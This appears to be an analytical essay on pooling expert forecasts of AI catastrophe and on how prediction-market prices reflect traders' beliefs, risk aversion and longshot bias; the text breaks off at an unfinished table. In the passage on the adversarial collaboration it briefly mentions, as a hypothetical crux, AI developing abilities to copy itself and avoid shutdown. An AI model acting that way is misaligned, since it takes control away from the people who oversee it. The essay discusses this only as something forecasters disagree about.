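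Only linear pools meet the first two requirements, and a linear pool meets the fourth only if one person has all the weight, which the third rules out. Dietrich and List make clear that the argument about linear pools needs more than two possible outcomes. For a single yes-or-no question, the log pool meets all four requirements. The requirements conflict once a survey distinguishes, say, extinction, disempowerment and neither.

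Some theorists doubt that these requirements matter much. *Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis* (2022) reports an objection from the statistician Dennis Lindley and others that an aggregate is nobody's belief and so need not behave like one. *Some Problems for Convex Bayesians* (2013) criticizes how the linear pool handles merged outcomes, using the example of a Mr. X who asks two professors whether Richard Nixon lives in New Jersey or California, and whether he is an extraterrestrial. If one professor takes the extraterrestrial theory seriously, Mr. X should ignore that professor's view on the residence as well. A rule that uses only the answers about residence can't take this into account.

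Elkin and Pettigrew are also unsure that pooling and learning should always give the same result in either order. When evidence arrives, it seems reasonable to give more weight to the people who had expected it, and updating the linear pool does this. The 58.2% is a weighted mean of the five new credences. The person who started at 50% has a weight of 52% instead of 20%, because that person had given the incident the highest probability.

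This suggests that the linear pool is the right probability for someone who believes that one of the five has the correct picture of AI, has no idea which, and would shift their trust as evidence came in. Dietrich and List argue that linear pooling can be fair to the participants but isn't justified as a way of finding the truth. Their objection seems too strong for someone choosing between rival pictures of the world, though it is a fair criticism of anyone who takes a mean without such a choice in mind.

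### When several people know more than one

The case for extremizing starts from the possibility that a group has more evidence than any of its members. *Modeling Probability Forecasts via Information Diversity* (Satopää, Pemantle and Ungar, 2014) gives the example of a basket that holds a fair coin and a two-headed coin. Someone draws a coin at random, and two forecasters each see it land heads. Each should be two-thirds confident that the coin has two heads. Their best joint answer is also two-thirds if they watched the same flip, but it rises to four-fifths if they watched separate flips.

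The odds start at 1 to 1 and double with every head, so they are 2 to 1 after one head and 4 to 1 after two. Both forecasters report 2 to 1, so the log pool is also 2 to 1, and squaring it gives 4 to 1. The two forecasts alone don't show whether to square it, because that depends on what the forecasters saw.

The same reasoning works for any number of people who start from the same credence. If o₀ is their shared starting odds and G is the geometric mean of their final odds, the combined odds are

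O = o₀ × (G/o₀)^a.

Setting a to 1 gives the ordinary log pool. When everyone has seen entirely separate evidence, a equals the number of people. Values in between roughly allow for partial overlap. The next table applies the formula to the row of five.

| Shared starting credence | Result with a = 2.5 | Result with a = 5, entirely separate evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.001% | 1 in 8.9 billion |
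| 10% | 0.03% | 1 in 1.4 million |
| 1% | 1.03% | 1.07% |
| 0.1% | 25% | 99% |

The same five beliefs can thus justify near-certainty that the catastrophe will happen or that it will not, depending on the probability everyone started from. If everyone started at 50%, the four people who ended up lower must all have found evidence against it. If everyone started at 0.1%, three of them found evidence for it, some of it very strong, and only one found evidence against it.

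Lichtendahl and colleagues' main complaint about earlier methods, including those of Satopää and colleagues, is that they either assume a starting point of 50% or leave the starting point out. Their example is rain in Phoenix, Arizona, where it rains on about 10% of days. A forecast of 40% there is more extreme than one of 30% because it is farther from 10%, even though it is closer to 50%. Extremizing should move an aggregate away from the shared starting point, and for a rare event that can mean moving it up. The figure of 0.001% for the row of five therefore depends on the assumption that everyone started from a 50% chance of an AI catastrophe.

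Extremizing has had some success. Satopää and colleagues tested several rules on forecasts by 44 superforecasters about 123 international events, 23 of which happened. They used the Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it didn't), so lower is better. The mean scored 0.132, the log pool 0.128 and their own extremizing rule 0.123. Always forecasting the overall frequency of 23 in 123 would have scored 0.152. The gain is modest, and results for events that happen about one time in five are a poor guide to events that most forecasters put below 1%.

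Satopää and colleagues also report that the average forecast of a superforecaster team often needs little or no extremizing. Team members discuss the questions and already know most of what their colleagues know. More sharing calls for less extremizing, and Lichtendahl and colleagues show that it can even call for the opposite. In one of their examples, two experts estimate the chance that a borrower will default, starting from 50%. Both know about one earlier loan that ended in default, and each also knows about one other loan. The first expert's other loan also defaulted, and this expert estimates 75%. The second expert's did not, and this expert estimates 50%. The mean is 62.5%, which is too high because it counts the shared default twice. Together the experts have seen two defaults in three loans, for which the correct forecast under the example's assumptions is 60%.

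A moderate, fixed amount of extremizing can improve the worst case. In *Are You Smarter Than a Random Expert?*, Neyman and Roughgarden (2021) study forecasts of quantities such as economic growth, assuming that each additional expert's information adds less than the one before. They measure success as a share of the improvement that someone with all the experts' information could achieve. With five experts, picking one at random guarantees 20% of that improvement, averaging guarantees about 34%, and extremizing the average by a fixed amount away from a known starting point guarantees about 41%. But no fixed amount is right both for experts who know the same things and for experts who know entirely different things, and the 41% guarantee requires a known starting point.

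If people instead share all their evidence but started from different credences, and that evidence multiplies everyone's odds by the same factor, the log pool correctly multiplies their pooled starting odds by that factor once. Raising the resulting odds to the power 2.5 counts the same evidence two and a half times. It also makes the pooled starting point more extreme, which no evidence supports. Dietrich and List likewise hold that if people with the same information all arrive at the same probability, the group should adopt it unchanged. Whether to extremize forecasts of AI catastrophe therefore depends on why the forecasters disagree.

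### How far apart forecasters are

Participants in the XPT estimated the chance that AI would reduce the human population below 5,000, which counted as extinction. Hadshar's summary, written with the Forecasting Research Institute, gives the median estimates of 88 superforecasters and 29 AI experts. These medians date from October 2022, before most of the recent progress in AI, and are relevant here because of the gap between the two groups.

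| AI causes extinction by | Superforecasters' median | AI experts' median | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.0001% | 0.02% | 200 |
| 2050 | 0.03% | 1.1% | 37 |
| 2100 | 0.38% | 3% | 8 |

As the horizon lengthens, the ratio between the groups shrinks but the difference in percentage points grows, from 0.02 to 2.6. The groups therefore disagree more about 2030 if disagreement is measured by the ratio, and more about 2100 if it is measured by the difference.

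The differences within each group were much larger. In the tournament's data, the highest superforecaster estimate for 2100 was about 100 billion times the lowest nonzero one. Apart from two outliers, the AI experts' estimates ranged from about one in a thousand to near-certainty. Many superforecasters would therefore reject their group's figure of 0.38% as absurdly high or far too low.

Combining the two groups requires deciding how much each should count. The log pool of their medians for 2100 is 1.1% if they count equally and 0.64% if each counts in proportion to its size. The ratio of 88 to 29 depended on who accepted the invitation, and nobody chose it as a judgement about who knows more.

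One could also give more weight to people who seem to have better judgement. For questions beyond 2030, the XPT rewarded participants for predicting the two groups' answers. Among the fifth of each group who did this best, the median forecasts for extinction by 2100 were 0.088% for superforecasters and 0.24% for experts. Counting only these participants would lower the experts' figure more than twelvefold without changing any individual's forecast. But there were just five such experts, and superforecasters may have predicted the answers well partly because they belong to a small community whose members have often discussed forecasts with one another.

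Metaculus' *Five years after AGI, will humans be extinct?* once showed almost the same pattern as the row of five. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is roughly AI that matches people across most kinds of mental work. When 70 people had answered, the median was 1.0% and the mean was 13.2%. If the site weighted everyone equally, the lower half of the forecasters contributed at most half a percentage point to that mean, so the upper half must have averaged at least 25%.

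The median and mean don't show how forecasts in the upper half were distributed. If 61 people said 1% and nine said 95%, the median would be 1% and the mean 13.1%. Both figures would be the same if 36 people said 1% and 34 said 26%, though almost half the group would then be seriously worried, rather than a handful being nearly certain of catastrophe. The log pool would differ between the two cases, at 2.6% and 5.4%, but a histogram would show the difference better. By October 2025, the combined forecast on will_aldred's (2024) question had doubled to 2%, with 142 forecasters. Such a rise can come from people changing their minds or from new people joining.

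### Medians that do not add up

A consistent person's probabilities for separate causes of extinction add up to their probability of extinction from any of them, apart from a small correction for overlap. A group's median probabilities need not add up. Suppose three people consider two causes, AI and pandemics. The first gives AI 8% and pandemics 0.1%, the second gives AI 0.1% and pandemics 8%, and the third gives 0.1% to both. The median for each cause is 0.1%, but the median total is 8.1%, because two of the three people give 8% to one of the causes. The means do add up, at about 2.7% for each cause and 5.5% in total.

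The XPT superforecasters' medians for extinction by 2100 were 0.38% for AI, 0.074% for nuclear weapons, 0.012% for pathogens and 0.0043% for causes unrelated to humans. These add up to 0.47%, but the median for extinction from all causes was 1%. Unlisted dangers may explain part of the difference, and the pathogen estimates come from a separate survey after the tournament. But a gap this large could appear even if each superforecaster's own estimates added up exactly, because medians need not add up. Subtracting the AI median from the all-cause median therefore does not give the superforecasters' median for all other causes.

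Dividing medians causes a similar problem. In the follow-up survey, the experts' median for extinction by 2100 was 6% if AGI arrived by 2070, and 3% if AI had made the world economy grow by more than 15% in a single year by that date. The corresponding group's median without any condition was 2%. If AI could cause extinction only after such a development, a consistent person with these numbers would give AGI a one-third chance and explosive growth a two-thirds chance. Attributing either forecast to the experts would be a mistake, because a different person may be in the middle for each question, and because the conditional questions asked about extinction without naming AI as the cause.

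### What the disagreement is about

In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute ran an adversarial collaboration, a study in which opponents work together to find out why they disagree. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues) describes how eleven "sceptics", nine of them superforecasters, met eleven "concerned" experts over eight weeks. The organisers chose people who disagreed strongly, and found the concerned participants through the effective altruism community and staff of Open Philanthropy, which funded the study. The study therefore shows how far apart informed people can be, but it can't be used to estimate how common each view is.

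The sceptics' median estimate of the probability of an existential catastrophe caused by AI by 2100 was 0.10% at the start of the project and 0.12% at the end. The concerned group's median fell from 25% to 20%. Many participants said that the project's arguments were not why they changed their estimates.

Lack of effort probably doesn't explain the disagreement. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31, and each group could summarise the other's arguments well. One reader of the study objected, though, that the sceptics' summary left out the argument the concerned group had put first, that survival requires many things to go right.

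The participants also looked for cruxes, questions whose answers would change their minds, and concentrated on ones that would resolve by 2030. One of the best was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, or a similar group would find that AI had developed dangerous abilities such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. Rosenberg and colleagues calculated that resolving one of the top cruxes would, on average, narrow the gap of 22.7 percentage points by about 1.2 points, or 5%. They point out that probably no single question could settle so large a disagreement, since people who knew of one would already disagree less. Several cruxes together might narrow it further, but the study did not measure how they overlap.

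The two groups agreed on more than their headline figures suggest. The median sceptic gave a 90% chance that AI will outperform humans in more than 95% of economically relevant fields by 2100, and the median concerned participant gave 88%. The sceptics gave a 30% chance of a broader set of very bad outcomes from AI within the next thousand years, including large falls in population or well-being, and the concerned group gave 40%. They differed mostly about speed. The concerned group's median estimate of when AI would replace humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, and the sceptics' was 2450.

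The two groups gave these dates from different starting points. The sceptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly, and wanted to see dangerous behaviour before believing theories about it. The concerned group started from cases in which a more intelligent species arrived and less intelligent ones died out, as many large mammals did after humans reached their continents. They were also more willing to trust arguments with several steps.

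Extremizing has little justification here. The participants had read the same background material and exchanged arguments for weeks, and they shared no starting credence to push an aggregate away from. Some of their evidence was still separate, because years of experience with AI or scored forecasting are hard to pass on in eight weeks. That might justify a little extremizing, but no one can say in which direction.

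Simple averages are not much better. If everyone in each group held its final median, the mean of all 22 credences would be 10% and the log pool 1.7%, and neither figure would be close to anyone's view. The median would be even less stable, since adding one sceptic would lower it to 0.12% and adding one concerned participant would raise it to 20%.

A reader learns more by treating the two figures as the results of two views of the world and asking how much to trust each. Somebody who gives the concerned view a 5% chance of being right, and the sceptical view 95%, arrives at 1.1%, about nine times the sceptics' own figure. At 50% each, the result is 10%, nearly all of it from the concerned view. The answer therefore depends mainly on how much credence the concerned view deserves, which no pooling formula can determine.

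## What does a market price measure when traders disagree?

An analyst who pools forecasts has to choose a formula, whereas a market price combines traders' beliefs according to how much each trader is willing to bet. The same five beliefs from the running example can therefore produce a price of 20%, 12.2% or 1.0%.

### How a contract finds its price

A "Yes" contract pays a dollar if the event happens, and a "No" contract pays a dollar if it doesn't. A pair is worth exactly a dollar, so if a Yes costs 20 cents, a No should cost 80. If the two prices added up to more than a dollar, someone could create pairs for a dollar each, sell the contracts separately and keep the difference. Selling a Yes without owning one amounts to buying a No.

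Traders want Yes contracts if they think the event is more likely than the price implies, and No contracts if they think it is less likely. The market clears at the price where the two sides want the same number of contracts. If traders want more Yes contracts than the other side will take on, the price of Yes rises and the price of No falls until the numbers match.

A trader's belief thus determines which side they take, but the size of their bet also depends on their money and attitude to risk. In the three cases below, p is the price and q is a trader's belief. Each of the five traders has $100, keeps the same belief throughout, pays no fees and is too small to move the price alone. We also assume that a dollar is worth the same to them whether or not the event happens, which is harmless for most contracts but implausible for extinction.

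### Traders who stake everything

Manski (2004), in *Interpreting the Predictions of Prediction Markets*, asked what justified reading prices as probabilities and found that researchers had been vague about it. The traders in Manski's model are risk-neutral, meaning they care only about their expected winnings. A trader whose probability q for the event is above the price p expects to gain q − p on every Yes contract, and so spends the whole budget on Yes. A trader with q below p spends the whole budget on No.

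Let s be the share of all the money that belongs to people who believe more than p. Per dollar of total budgets, they buy s/p Yes contracts, and the others buy (1 − s)/(1 − p) No contracts. These numbers are equal only if

s = p.

The price therefore equals the share of the traders' total budget held by those who think the event is more likely than the price implies. In the row of five, the price is 20%. One trader puts the probability above 20% and spends $100 on 500 Yes contracts at 20 cents each. The other four spend a total of $400 on 500 No contracts at 80 cents each.

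The price here hardly depends on how far each trader's belief is from it. It would still be 20% if the trader at 50% moved to 90% or to 21%, or if the other four all moved to zero. Manski points out that you can't tell anything from the price about how widely beliefs are spread.

It does put limits on their mean. At a price of p, a share p of the budgets belongs to people above p, and the rest belongs to people below it. The mean is lowest if the people above are only just above and everyone else is at zero, which gives p × p. It is highest if the people above are certain and everyone else is only just below p, which gives p × 1 + (1 − p) × p. The mean belief therefore lies between

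p² and 2p − p².

Manski's example is a contract on whether Saddam Hussein would lose power by June 2003. It cost 75 cents in early October 2002, so the mean belief could have been anywhere from 56% to 94%. At a price of 5%, the mean belief could be anywhere from 0.25% to 9.75%. Manifold's market about AI wiping out humanity is at 14%, so its traders' mean belief could be anywhere from 2% to 26% if they behaved as Manski assumes.

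Manski concludes that prices near zero are very informative about the mean, because the limits are close together. They are 9.5 percentage points apart at a price of 5%, compared with 50 points at a price of 50%. But the ratio between the limits grows as the price falls. The upper limit is three times the lower one at a price of 50%, 39 times at 5% and 199 times at 1%. A price of 5% is therefore little help in judging whether a risk is nearer one in ten or one in four hundred.

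### Traders who hold something back

Few people would put all their money on a contract because they thought it was priced a cent too low. A common model of this caution is log utility, in which each doubling of wealth is worth the same, whether from $100 to $200 or from $1,000 to $2,000, and losing everything is infinitely bad.

A trader with wealth y who buys x Yes contracts ends up with y + x(1 − p) if the event happens and y − xp if it does not. With log utility, the trader chooses x to maximise

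q ln[y + x(1 − p)] + (1 − q) ln[y − xp].

Setting the derivative to zero and solving for x gives

x = y(q − p) / [p(1 − p)].

A negative x means selling. The size of the bet is proportional to the trader's wealth and to the gap between belief and price. The market clears when all these bets add up to zero. The factor p(1 − p) is the same for everyone and drops out, which leaves

p = (y₁q₁ + y₂q₂ + … + yₙqₙ) / (y₁ + y₂ + … + yₙ).

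This is the mean belief, weighted by each person's wealth. *Risk Aversion, Beliefs, and Prediction Market Equilibrium* (Gjerstad, 2004) and *Interpreting Prediction Market Prices as Probabilities* (Wolfers and Zitzewitz, 2006) derived the result independently, in reply to Manski.

With equal wealth, the five traders produce a price of 12.2%. The trader who puts the risk at 50% spends only $43, on 352 contracts. The most sceptical trader, who puts it at one in ten thousand, sells 114 contracts and stands to win $13.91 or lose $99.92. Because that loss would take nearly all of their $100, they would sell only a little more even if their belief fell to zero. That is why very low beliefs have so little effect on this price.

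### Traders whose bets ignore their wealth

Under constant absolute risk aversion, a person makes the same bet whether they own $1,000 or $1 million. The utility of wealth w is −e^(−cw), where c measures risk aversion. Its inverse, 1/c, is the person's risk tolerance, an amount in dollars. Pennock and Wellman (1997), in *Representing Aggregate Belief through the Competitive Equilibrium of a Securities Market*, work out the demand. The best x satisfies

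q(1 − p)e^(−c(1 − p)x) = (1 − q)p e^(cpx),

and taking logarithms gives

x = (1/c) × {ln[q/(1 − q)] − ln[p/(1 − p)]}.

Each trader's bet now depends on the gap between their log odds and the log odds of the price. When the bets add up to zero, the log odds of the price are the average of the traders' log odds, weighted by risk tolerance. This average is the log pool, which gives 1.0% for the row of five if the traders have equal risk tolerance.

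The difference from log utility comes mainly from the sceptics. If everyone's risk tolerance is $100, the trader who puts the probability at 0.01% sells 463 contracts, risking $458 to win $4.69. Pennock and Wellman deliberately set no budgets and rely on risk aversion to keep bets finite, but a real exchange usually makes traders deposit what they could lose. If a deposit rule kept everyone's possible loss to $100, the three traders with the lowest estimates could not sell as much as they wanted, and the price would rise sixfold, to 6.3%.

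Pennock and Wellman see their result as an answer to an old complaint about pooling experts' opinions, which is that nobody can explain how the experts should be weighted. In a market, a trader's weight depends on how much risk they accept. This makes the weights less arbitrary, but traders who accept more risk don't necessarily know more.

### Giving one trader more money

The next table shows what happens if the person at 50% has $400 and the others still have $100, and then if the person at 0.01% has the $400 instead.

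| Traders | Equal wealth | 50% believer four times as rich | 0.01% believer four times as rich |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk-neutral, stake everything | 20% | 50% | 12.5% |
| Log utility | 12.2% | 26.4% | 7.6% |
| Constant absolute risk aversion, equal tolerance | 1.0% | 1.0% | 1.0% |
| The same, but tolerance also four times as high | 1.0% | 5.4% | 0.18% |

In the risk-neutral market, one rich believer can move the price to their own estimate of the probability. Here that estimate is 50%, and the price stops there because the believer would also sell at any higher price. Under constant absolute risk aversion, giving a trader more money doesn't change the price unless it also makes them more willing to take risks, which it probably would.

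Wolfers and Zitzewitz suggest that weighting beliefs by wealth may be an advantage if people with a record of good judgement have become richer. Wealth can reflect judgement in this way only after many bets have paid out. Kets, Pennock and colleagues, in *Betting Strategies, Market Selection, and the Wisdom of Crowds*, study how wealth and prices change when people bet repeatedly on an event with a fixed probability. Traders in a contract on human extinction have not become rich by being right about extinction, so their wealth might come from forecasting elections or from something unrelated to forecasting.

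A market price also gives no weight to people who don't trade. *Diversity, Efficiency, and Incentives in Political Prediction Markets* (2026) describes a price as, at best, an average of traders' beliefs weighted by money, and finds that traders in political markets differ a lot from voters in general. People who don't bet on catastrophe because they find it distasteful are left out of the price, even if they know a lot about the risk.

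### How close is the price to the mean?

Manski, Gjerstad, and Wolfers and Zitzewitz agree on the mathematics. They disagree about which traders and which beliefs are realistic.

Manski introduced the risk-neutral model as possibly a "best-case scenario" for reading beliefs from prices. Wolfers and Zitzewitz reply that it is the worst case. Risk-neutral traders bet everything as soon as the price differs from their belief, while cautious traders bet a little on a small gap and more on a large one. The size of a cautious trader's bet therefore reflects how far their belief is from the price, and the price ends up near the mean belief. Gjerstad adds that the beliefs that produce Manski's limits are peculiar because they cluster at two points far apart. Gjerstad calculates that the price is very near the mean when beliefs cluster around one value and traders have ordinary levels of risk aversion.

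To compare ordinary levels, economists use relative risk aversion, usually written γ. It describes how reluctant people are to risk a given share of their wealth. Risk neutrality is γ = 0 and log utility is γ = 1. A trader's best bet satisfies

(wealth if the event happens) / (wealth if it does not) = (odds the trader believes / odds of the price)^(1/γ).

The larger γ is, the less the trader's wealth depends on the outcome. Gjerstad cites typical estimates of 0.5 to 1.5. For the row of five, with equal wealth, the prices are as follows.

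| Relative risk aversion γ | Price |
|---|---|
| 0 (risk-neutral) | 20% |
| 0.5 | 17.6% |
| 1 (log utility) | 12.2% |
| 1.5 | 8.7% |
| 3 | 4.3% |
| 5 | 2.6% |
| Very large | 1.0% |

As γ grows, every bet becomes small compared with the trader's wealth, and the price approaches the log pool. The risk-neutral price, the mean and the log pool are therefore three points on a single scale set by γ. Even within Gjerstad's typical range, the price for this row varies from 17.6% to 8.7%, so it isn't "very near" the mean.

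*Prediction market prices under risk aversion and heterogeneous beliefs* (He and Treich, 2017) proves that when traders have the same wealth and the same attitude to risk, log utility is the only case in which the price of a yes-or-no contract equals the mean belief for every possible set of beliefs. If beliefs are symmetric around their mean, less cautious traders (γ below 1) push the price towards 50% and more cautious traders (γ above 1) push it away. The price of an unlikely event is therefore above the mean in the first case and below it in the second. The row of five follows this pattern although its beliefs are far from symmetric, but some other lopsided groups do not. In the paper's example, γ is 0.5, three-quarters of the traders believe 10% and the rest believe 90%. The price is 27.2%, below the mean of 30% even though γ is below 1.

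The price also depends on how cautious each trader is. Suppose one trader believes 10% and another 90%, both with constant absolute risk aversion. The price is 25% if the trader who believes 90% is three times as risk-averse as the other, and 75% if the reverse is true. With some less common attitudes to risk, the same two beliefs can have three clearing prices (23.5%, 50% and 76.4%), and the beliefs don't determine which one the market reaches.

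Wolfers and Zitzewitz accept that prices can differ from traders' mean belief, but argue that the gap is usually small. When they modeled beliefs as spread evenly over a range of 10 percentage points, prices mostly stayed within one percentage point of the mean, except with risk-neutral traders. Doubling the range widened the gap, but it was still small for traders with ordinary risk aversion.

They also compared real prices with real beliefs. On the eve of the 2004 American presidential election, a contract on George W. Bush cost 55 cents, and polls found that 62% of people thought Bush more likely to win. Together, these figures imply a mean belief between 54% and 59%, depending on the assumed risk aversion and distribution of beliefs. Another comparison used 1.4 million forecasts from an American football contest. Betting prices for the same games were close to the contestants' mean forecast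 but slightly farther from 50%, which fits a γ of about 5. A γ of 1 or 2 was a better fit when they compared stock option prices with survey answers about the chance of a large rise in share prices.

This is decent evidence that a price of 55% means something like 55%, but the evidence is weaker for contracts on AI catastrophe. In the football data, a γ of 5 made little difference because most contestants held similar views. In the row of five, raising γ from 1 to 5 cuts the price from 12.2% to 2.6%. Wolfers and Zitzewitz warn that prices may be less useful when they are close to zero or one, or when beliefs are especially dispersed. Both conditions are likely to hold for AI catastrophe. They rightly call an error of one percentage point small for an election, but it would double a price of 1%.

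Beliefs about AI can also cluster at two distant points, as in Manski's supposedly implausible cases. In the 2023 adversarial collaboration, eleven sceptics ended with a median probability of existential catastrophe of 0.12%, and eleven concerned participants ended with a median of 20%. If everyone held their group's median belief and had the same amount of money, the market price would be 20% with risk-neutral traders, 10% with log-utility traders, and 1.7% with traders who had equal constant absolute risk aversion. A newspaper could report any of these prices as the market's probability of existential catastrophe.

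Manski preferred to ask people for their probabilities directly, with payments for accuracy if necessary. A survey can include people who would never trade, and it shows how much respondents disagree. Asking directly seems right when the aim is to find out what people believe, although the surveys of AI risk have shown how much an answer can depend on its format. The final version, Manski (2005), acknowledges the results on risk aversion and concludes that a price generally reflects beliefs, budgets and risk preferences together.

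Fees and thin trading also distort prices. *The Shape of Macroeconomic Beliefs* (2026), which uses prices from the exchange Kalshi, mentions outdated quotes and gaps between buying and selling prices.

### More than two outcomes

A market that lists extinction and disempowerment separately can give a different total from one that lists only existential catastrophe. Take again the two people who both put existential catastrophe at 10%, where one splits it into 9% extinction and 1% disempowerment and the other does the reverse. With a single contract, they have nothing to bet on and the price is 10%. With separate contracts, as He and Treich show, the total can differ from the 10% that both accept if the traders have constant absolute risk aversion. In this example, the two prices would add up to 6.25%, as in the log pool. If the traders instead have log utility and equal wealth, the total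 remains 10%.

Dealers' offers to buy and sell may also fail to determine a single set of probabilities. In the model in *Who Aggregates Information?* (2026), this happens when there are three or more outcomes.

### When traders learn from the price

So far we have assumed that traders ignore one another. But a thoughtful person who puts the probability at 0.01% and sees a price of 12% might wonder what the buyers know.

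Manski shows that a good deal of such learning leaves the risk-neutral price unchanged. If everyone in the row moves halfway from their belief to the price of 20%, their mean rises from 12.2% to 16.1%, but the price stays the same because the same person is still above 20% and the same four are still below it. With log utility and equal wealth, the price also stays the same if everyone moves the same fraction of the way towards it, but it rises if the sceptics move a larger fraction than the believer.

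If traders start from the same beliefs, know this about each other and draw every correct conclusion from what they see, the price can reveal everything they know between them, and they end up agreeing. This idealized theory is behind the claim that markets gather scattered information. It doesn't describe people who have read the same arguments about AI and still give estimates that differ a hundredfold.

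Ottaviani and Sørensen (2009), in *Aggregation of Information and Beliefs*, model traders who learn correctly from prices but start from different beliefs. In their model, the price reacts too little to new information if traders are risk-neutral with limited budgets, or if they become less cautious as they grow richer. With risk-neutral traders, wider disagreement makes this underreaction stronger.

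The row of five shows how this can happen. Suppose that before trading opens, everyone learns of the alarming incident from the pooling example, which multiplies each trader's odds by ten. Risk-neutral traders would set a price of 40% instead of 20%, and log-utility traders 30.8% instead of 12.2%. In both cases, the odds implied by the price rise only about threefold. If traders have constant absolute risk aversion, those odds rise tenfold.

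If the news comes after people have traded, the log-utility price instead jumps to 58.2%, the same figure as when the mean is updated. The person at 50% already holds hundreds of Yes contracts, and the news makes them so valuable that this person ends up with about half of the group's wealth. Two markets with the same people and the same information can therefore have different prices, 30.8% if trading opens after the news and 58.2% if it opens before.

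Experiments can test how people learn from prices. Mantovani and Filippin, in *When do prediction markets return average beliefs?*, had 440 participants trade in groups of eleven. In each round, a computer chose an urn with 47, 49, 51 or 53 blue marbles out of 100, and a contract paid out if most of the marbles were blue. Each trader received a private clue, a number within five of the true number of blue marbles. A trader told "42" could rule out a blue majority, while one told "50" learned nothing. Mantovani and Filippin knew all the clues, so they could calculate what the average belief in a blue majority should be, which ranged from 29% to 71% depending on the urn.

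The experimenters sorted participants into more and less risk-averse groups and found no significant difference in prices. This counts against the theory, though with 20 groups of each kind the experiment could reliably detect only a large effect. The trading rules mattered more. In some groups, participants submitted sealed orders and a computer calculated a single price from them, which stayed too close to 50%. In other groups, participants traded openly for three minutes and could see each other's offers. Closing prices in those groups did not differ significantly from the average belief.

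The open market was less accurate. In 90% of its rounds, the closing price was closer to the average belief than to the contract's actual value. Traders also moved their beliefs towards the price even when it was misleading, and some of those with the best clues ended up farther from the truth. A group can therefore agree more after trading without having learned anything about the event.

The price could also be easier to manipulate if traders tend to follow it. *How manipulable are prediction markets?* (2025) simulates traders with fixed beliefs spread evenly from 0 to 100%. When an outsider buys enough contracts to push the price from 50% to 55%, the traders' reactions begin to move it back. Traders who took the higher price as evidence that the event was more likely would have less reason to sell.

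### When a program sets the price

Contracts on obscure or distant events often attract too few people for buyers and sellers to find each other. Many such markets use an automated market maker, a program that always offers to trade and raises its price as people buy.

*Information Aggregation in Exponential Family Markets* (Abernethy, Kutty and colleagues, 2014) shows that such a program may not combine beliefs at all. A risk-neutral trader with enough money keeps buying or selling until the price equals their own belief. The next trader does the same, so the final price is the belief of whoever traded last. In the row of five, the final price could be 50% or 0.01%.

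Traders with constant absolute risk aversion stop trading earlier, and the market then settles at a log pool of their forecasts plus one more, the program's starting price. The weight on the starting price depends on how many contracts people must buy to move the price. If the program starts at 50% and has the same weight as one trader, the row of five ends at 2.1% instead of 1.0%. If it has as much weight as all five together, the price ends at 9.2%, mostly because of a default setting that isn't anyone's opinion about AI.

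*Price Interpretability of Prediction Markets* (Yu, Gao and colleagues, 2022) extends the analysis to traders who return repeatedly. If traders have constant absolute risk aversion, the price converges to a geometric mean of their beliefs, whatever order they trade in. If they have constant relative risk aversion, which includes log utility, the price it converges to depends on their beliefs, wealth and attitudes to risk. The order of trading can also affect it, but less as the number of traders grows. These results require every trader to keep returning. A trader who buys once and forgets about the market may disagree with later prices without affecting them, and a contract that runs until 2100 may have many such traders.

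## How far are prices of unlikely events inflated?

Researchers can't observe traders' beliefs in a real market, so they count how often contracts at a given price pay out. They often find that contracts on unlikely outcomes cost more than their payout rate justifies, a pattern economists call longshot bias.

### Comparing prices with outcomes

To measure the bias, researchers take many contracts that sold at about the same price and work out what share of them paid. If 5-cent contracts pay out 3% of the time, a buyer of a hundred spends $5 and gets back $3 on average, a loss of 40%. With p for the price and q for the share that pay out, the average return before fees is

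R = (q − p)/p, and therefore q = p(1 + R).

Measuring losses as a percentage of the price makes small pricing errors look large for cheap contracts. When a contract is overpriced by two cents, buyers lose an average of 40% if it sells for 5 cents but only 4% if it sells for 50 cents.

The earliest evidence comes from horse racing, where Griffith noticed the bias in 1949. *Explaining the Favorite-Longshot Bias* (Snowberg and Wolfers, 2010) covers the 6.4 million times a horse started a race in the United States between 1992 and 2001. Bets at odds of 100 to 1 or longer lost about 61% of the stake, while bets on the favourite lost 5.5%. Random bets lost 23%, partly because the track keeps a share. But *Prices, Probabilities, and Parlays* (2026) cites evidence of the reverse pattern in American baseball and hockey betting.

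*Makers and Takers* (Bürgi, Deng and Whelan, 2026) looked for the bias in 46,282 Kalshi contracts from 2021 to April 2025. It used the last price before each market closed and, where possible, daily prices up to ten days earlier, for a total of 313,972 Yes and No prices. People who paid less than 10 cents lost over 60% of their money, while people who paid more than 50 cents made a small profit. The bias was present even in the busiest fifth of markets, though it seems to have weakened in 2025.

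The losses also depended on how people traded. On Kalshi, a "maker" posts an offer and a "taker" accepts it. Takers lost 31.5% on the average contract and makers lost 9.6%. Takers get worse prices, and during this period only they paid fees. The fee on a 5-cent contract was about a third of a cent, or nearly 7% of the price. A 95-cent contract had the same fee, less than 0.4% of its price. But makers also lost money on cheap contracts, so fees can't explain all of the losses.

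### One set of trades, three averages

The evidence from Polymarket, an exchange that settles its trades on a blockchain, is less clear. In *The Favorite–Longshot Bias in Prediction Markets*, Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe (2026) analysed 588 million trades by 2.48 million accounts between November 2022 and March 2026. They calculated what each purchase would have earned, before fees, if the buyer had held it until the outcome was known. The average return on purchases below 10 cents depended on what they averaged over.

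| What counts equally | Average return | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Every dollar | −19.3% | −47.0% to +8.3% |
| Every contract | −6.3% | −8.4% to −4.2% |
| Every event | +4.1% | +1.3% to +6.9% |

An event is a group of related contracts, such as one for each candidate in an election. Suppose there are equal numbers of elections and court cases. Each election has nine longshot contracts, which lose 20% on average, and each court case has one, which gains 40% on average. The average contract then loses 14%, but the average event gains 10%. If 95% of the money goes into elections, the average dollar loses 17%. Polymarket's figures differ for the same reasons. Longshots did worse in events with many contracts and in those that attracted the most longshot money.

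Even the average over contracts depends on whether mispricing is measured by returns or in percentage points. The average longshot contract lost 6.3%, yet with the same weighting, longshots paid out 0.24 percentage points more often than their prices implied. Suppose one contract costs 1 cent and never pays out, while another costs 8 cents and pays out 10% of the time. Their errors are −1 and +2 points, which average +0.5 points, but their returns are −100% and +25%, which average −37.5%. A reader who wants a probability may care more about the error in points, while a trader cares about the return.

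The results also varied by subject. In the table below, an asterisk marks averages whose 95% interval includes zero.

| Subject | Return per contract, below 10 cents | Return per dollar, below 10 cents |
|---|---|---|
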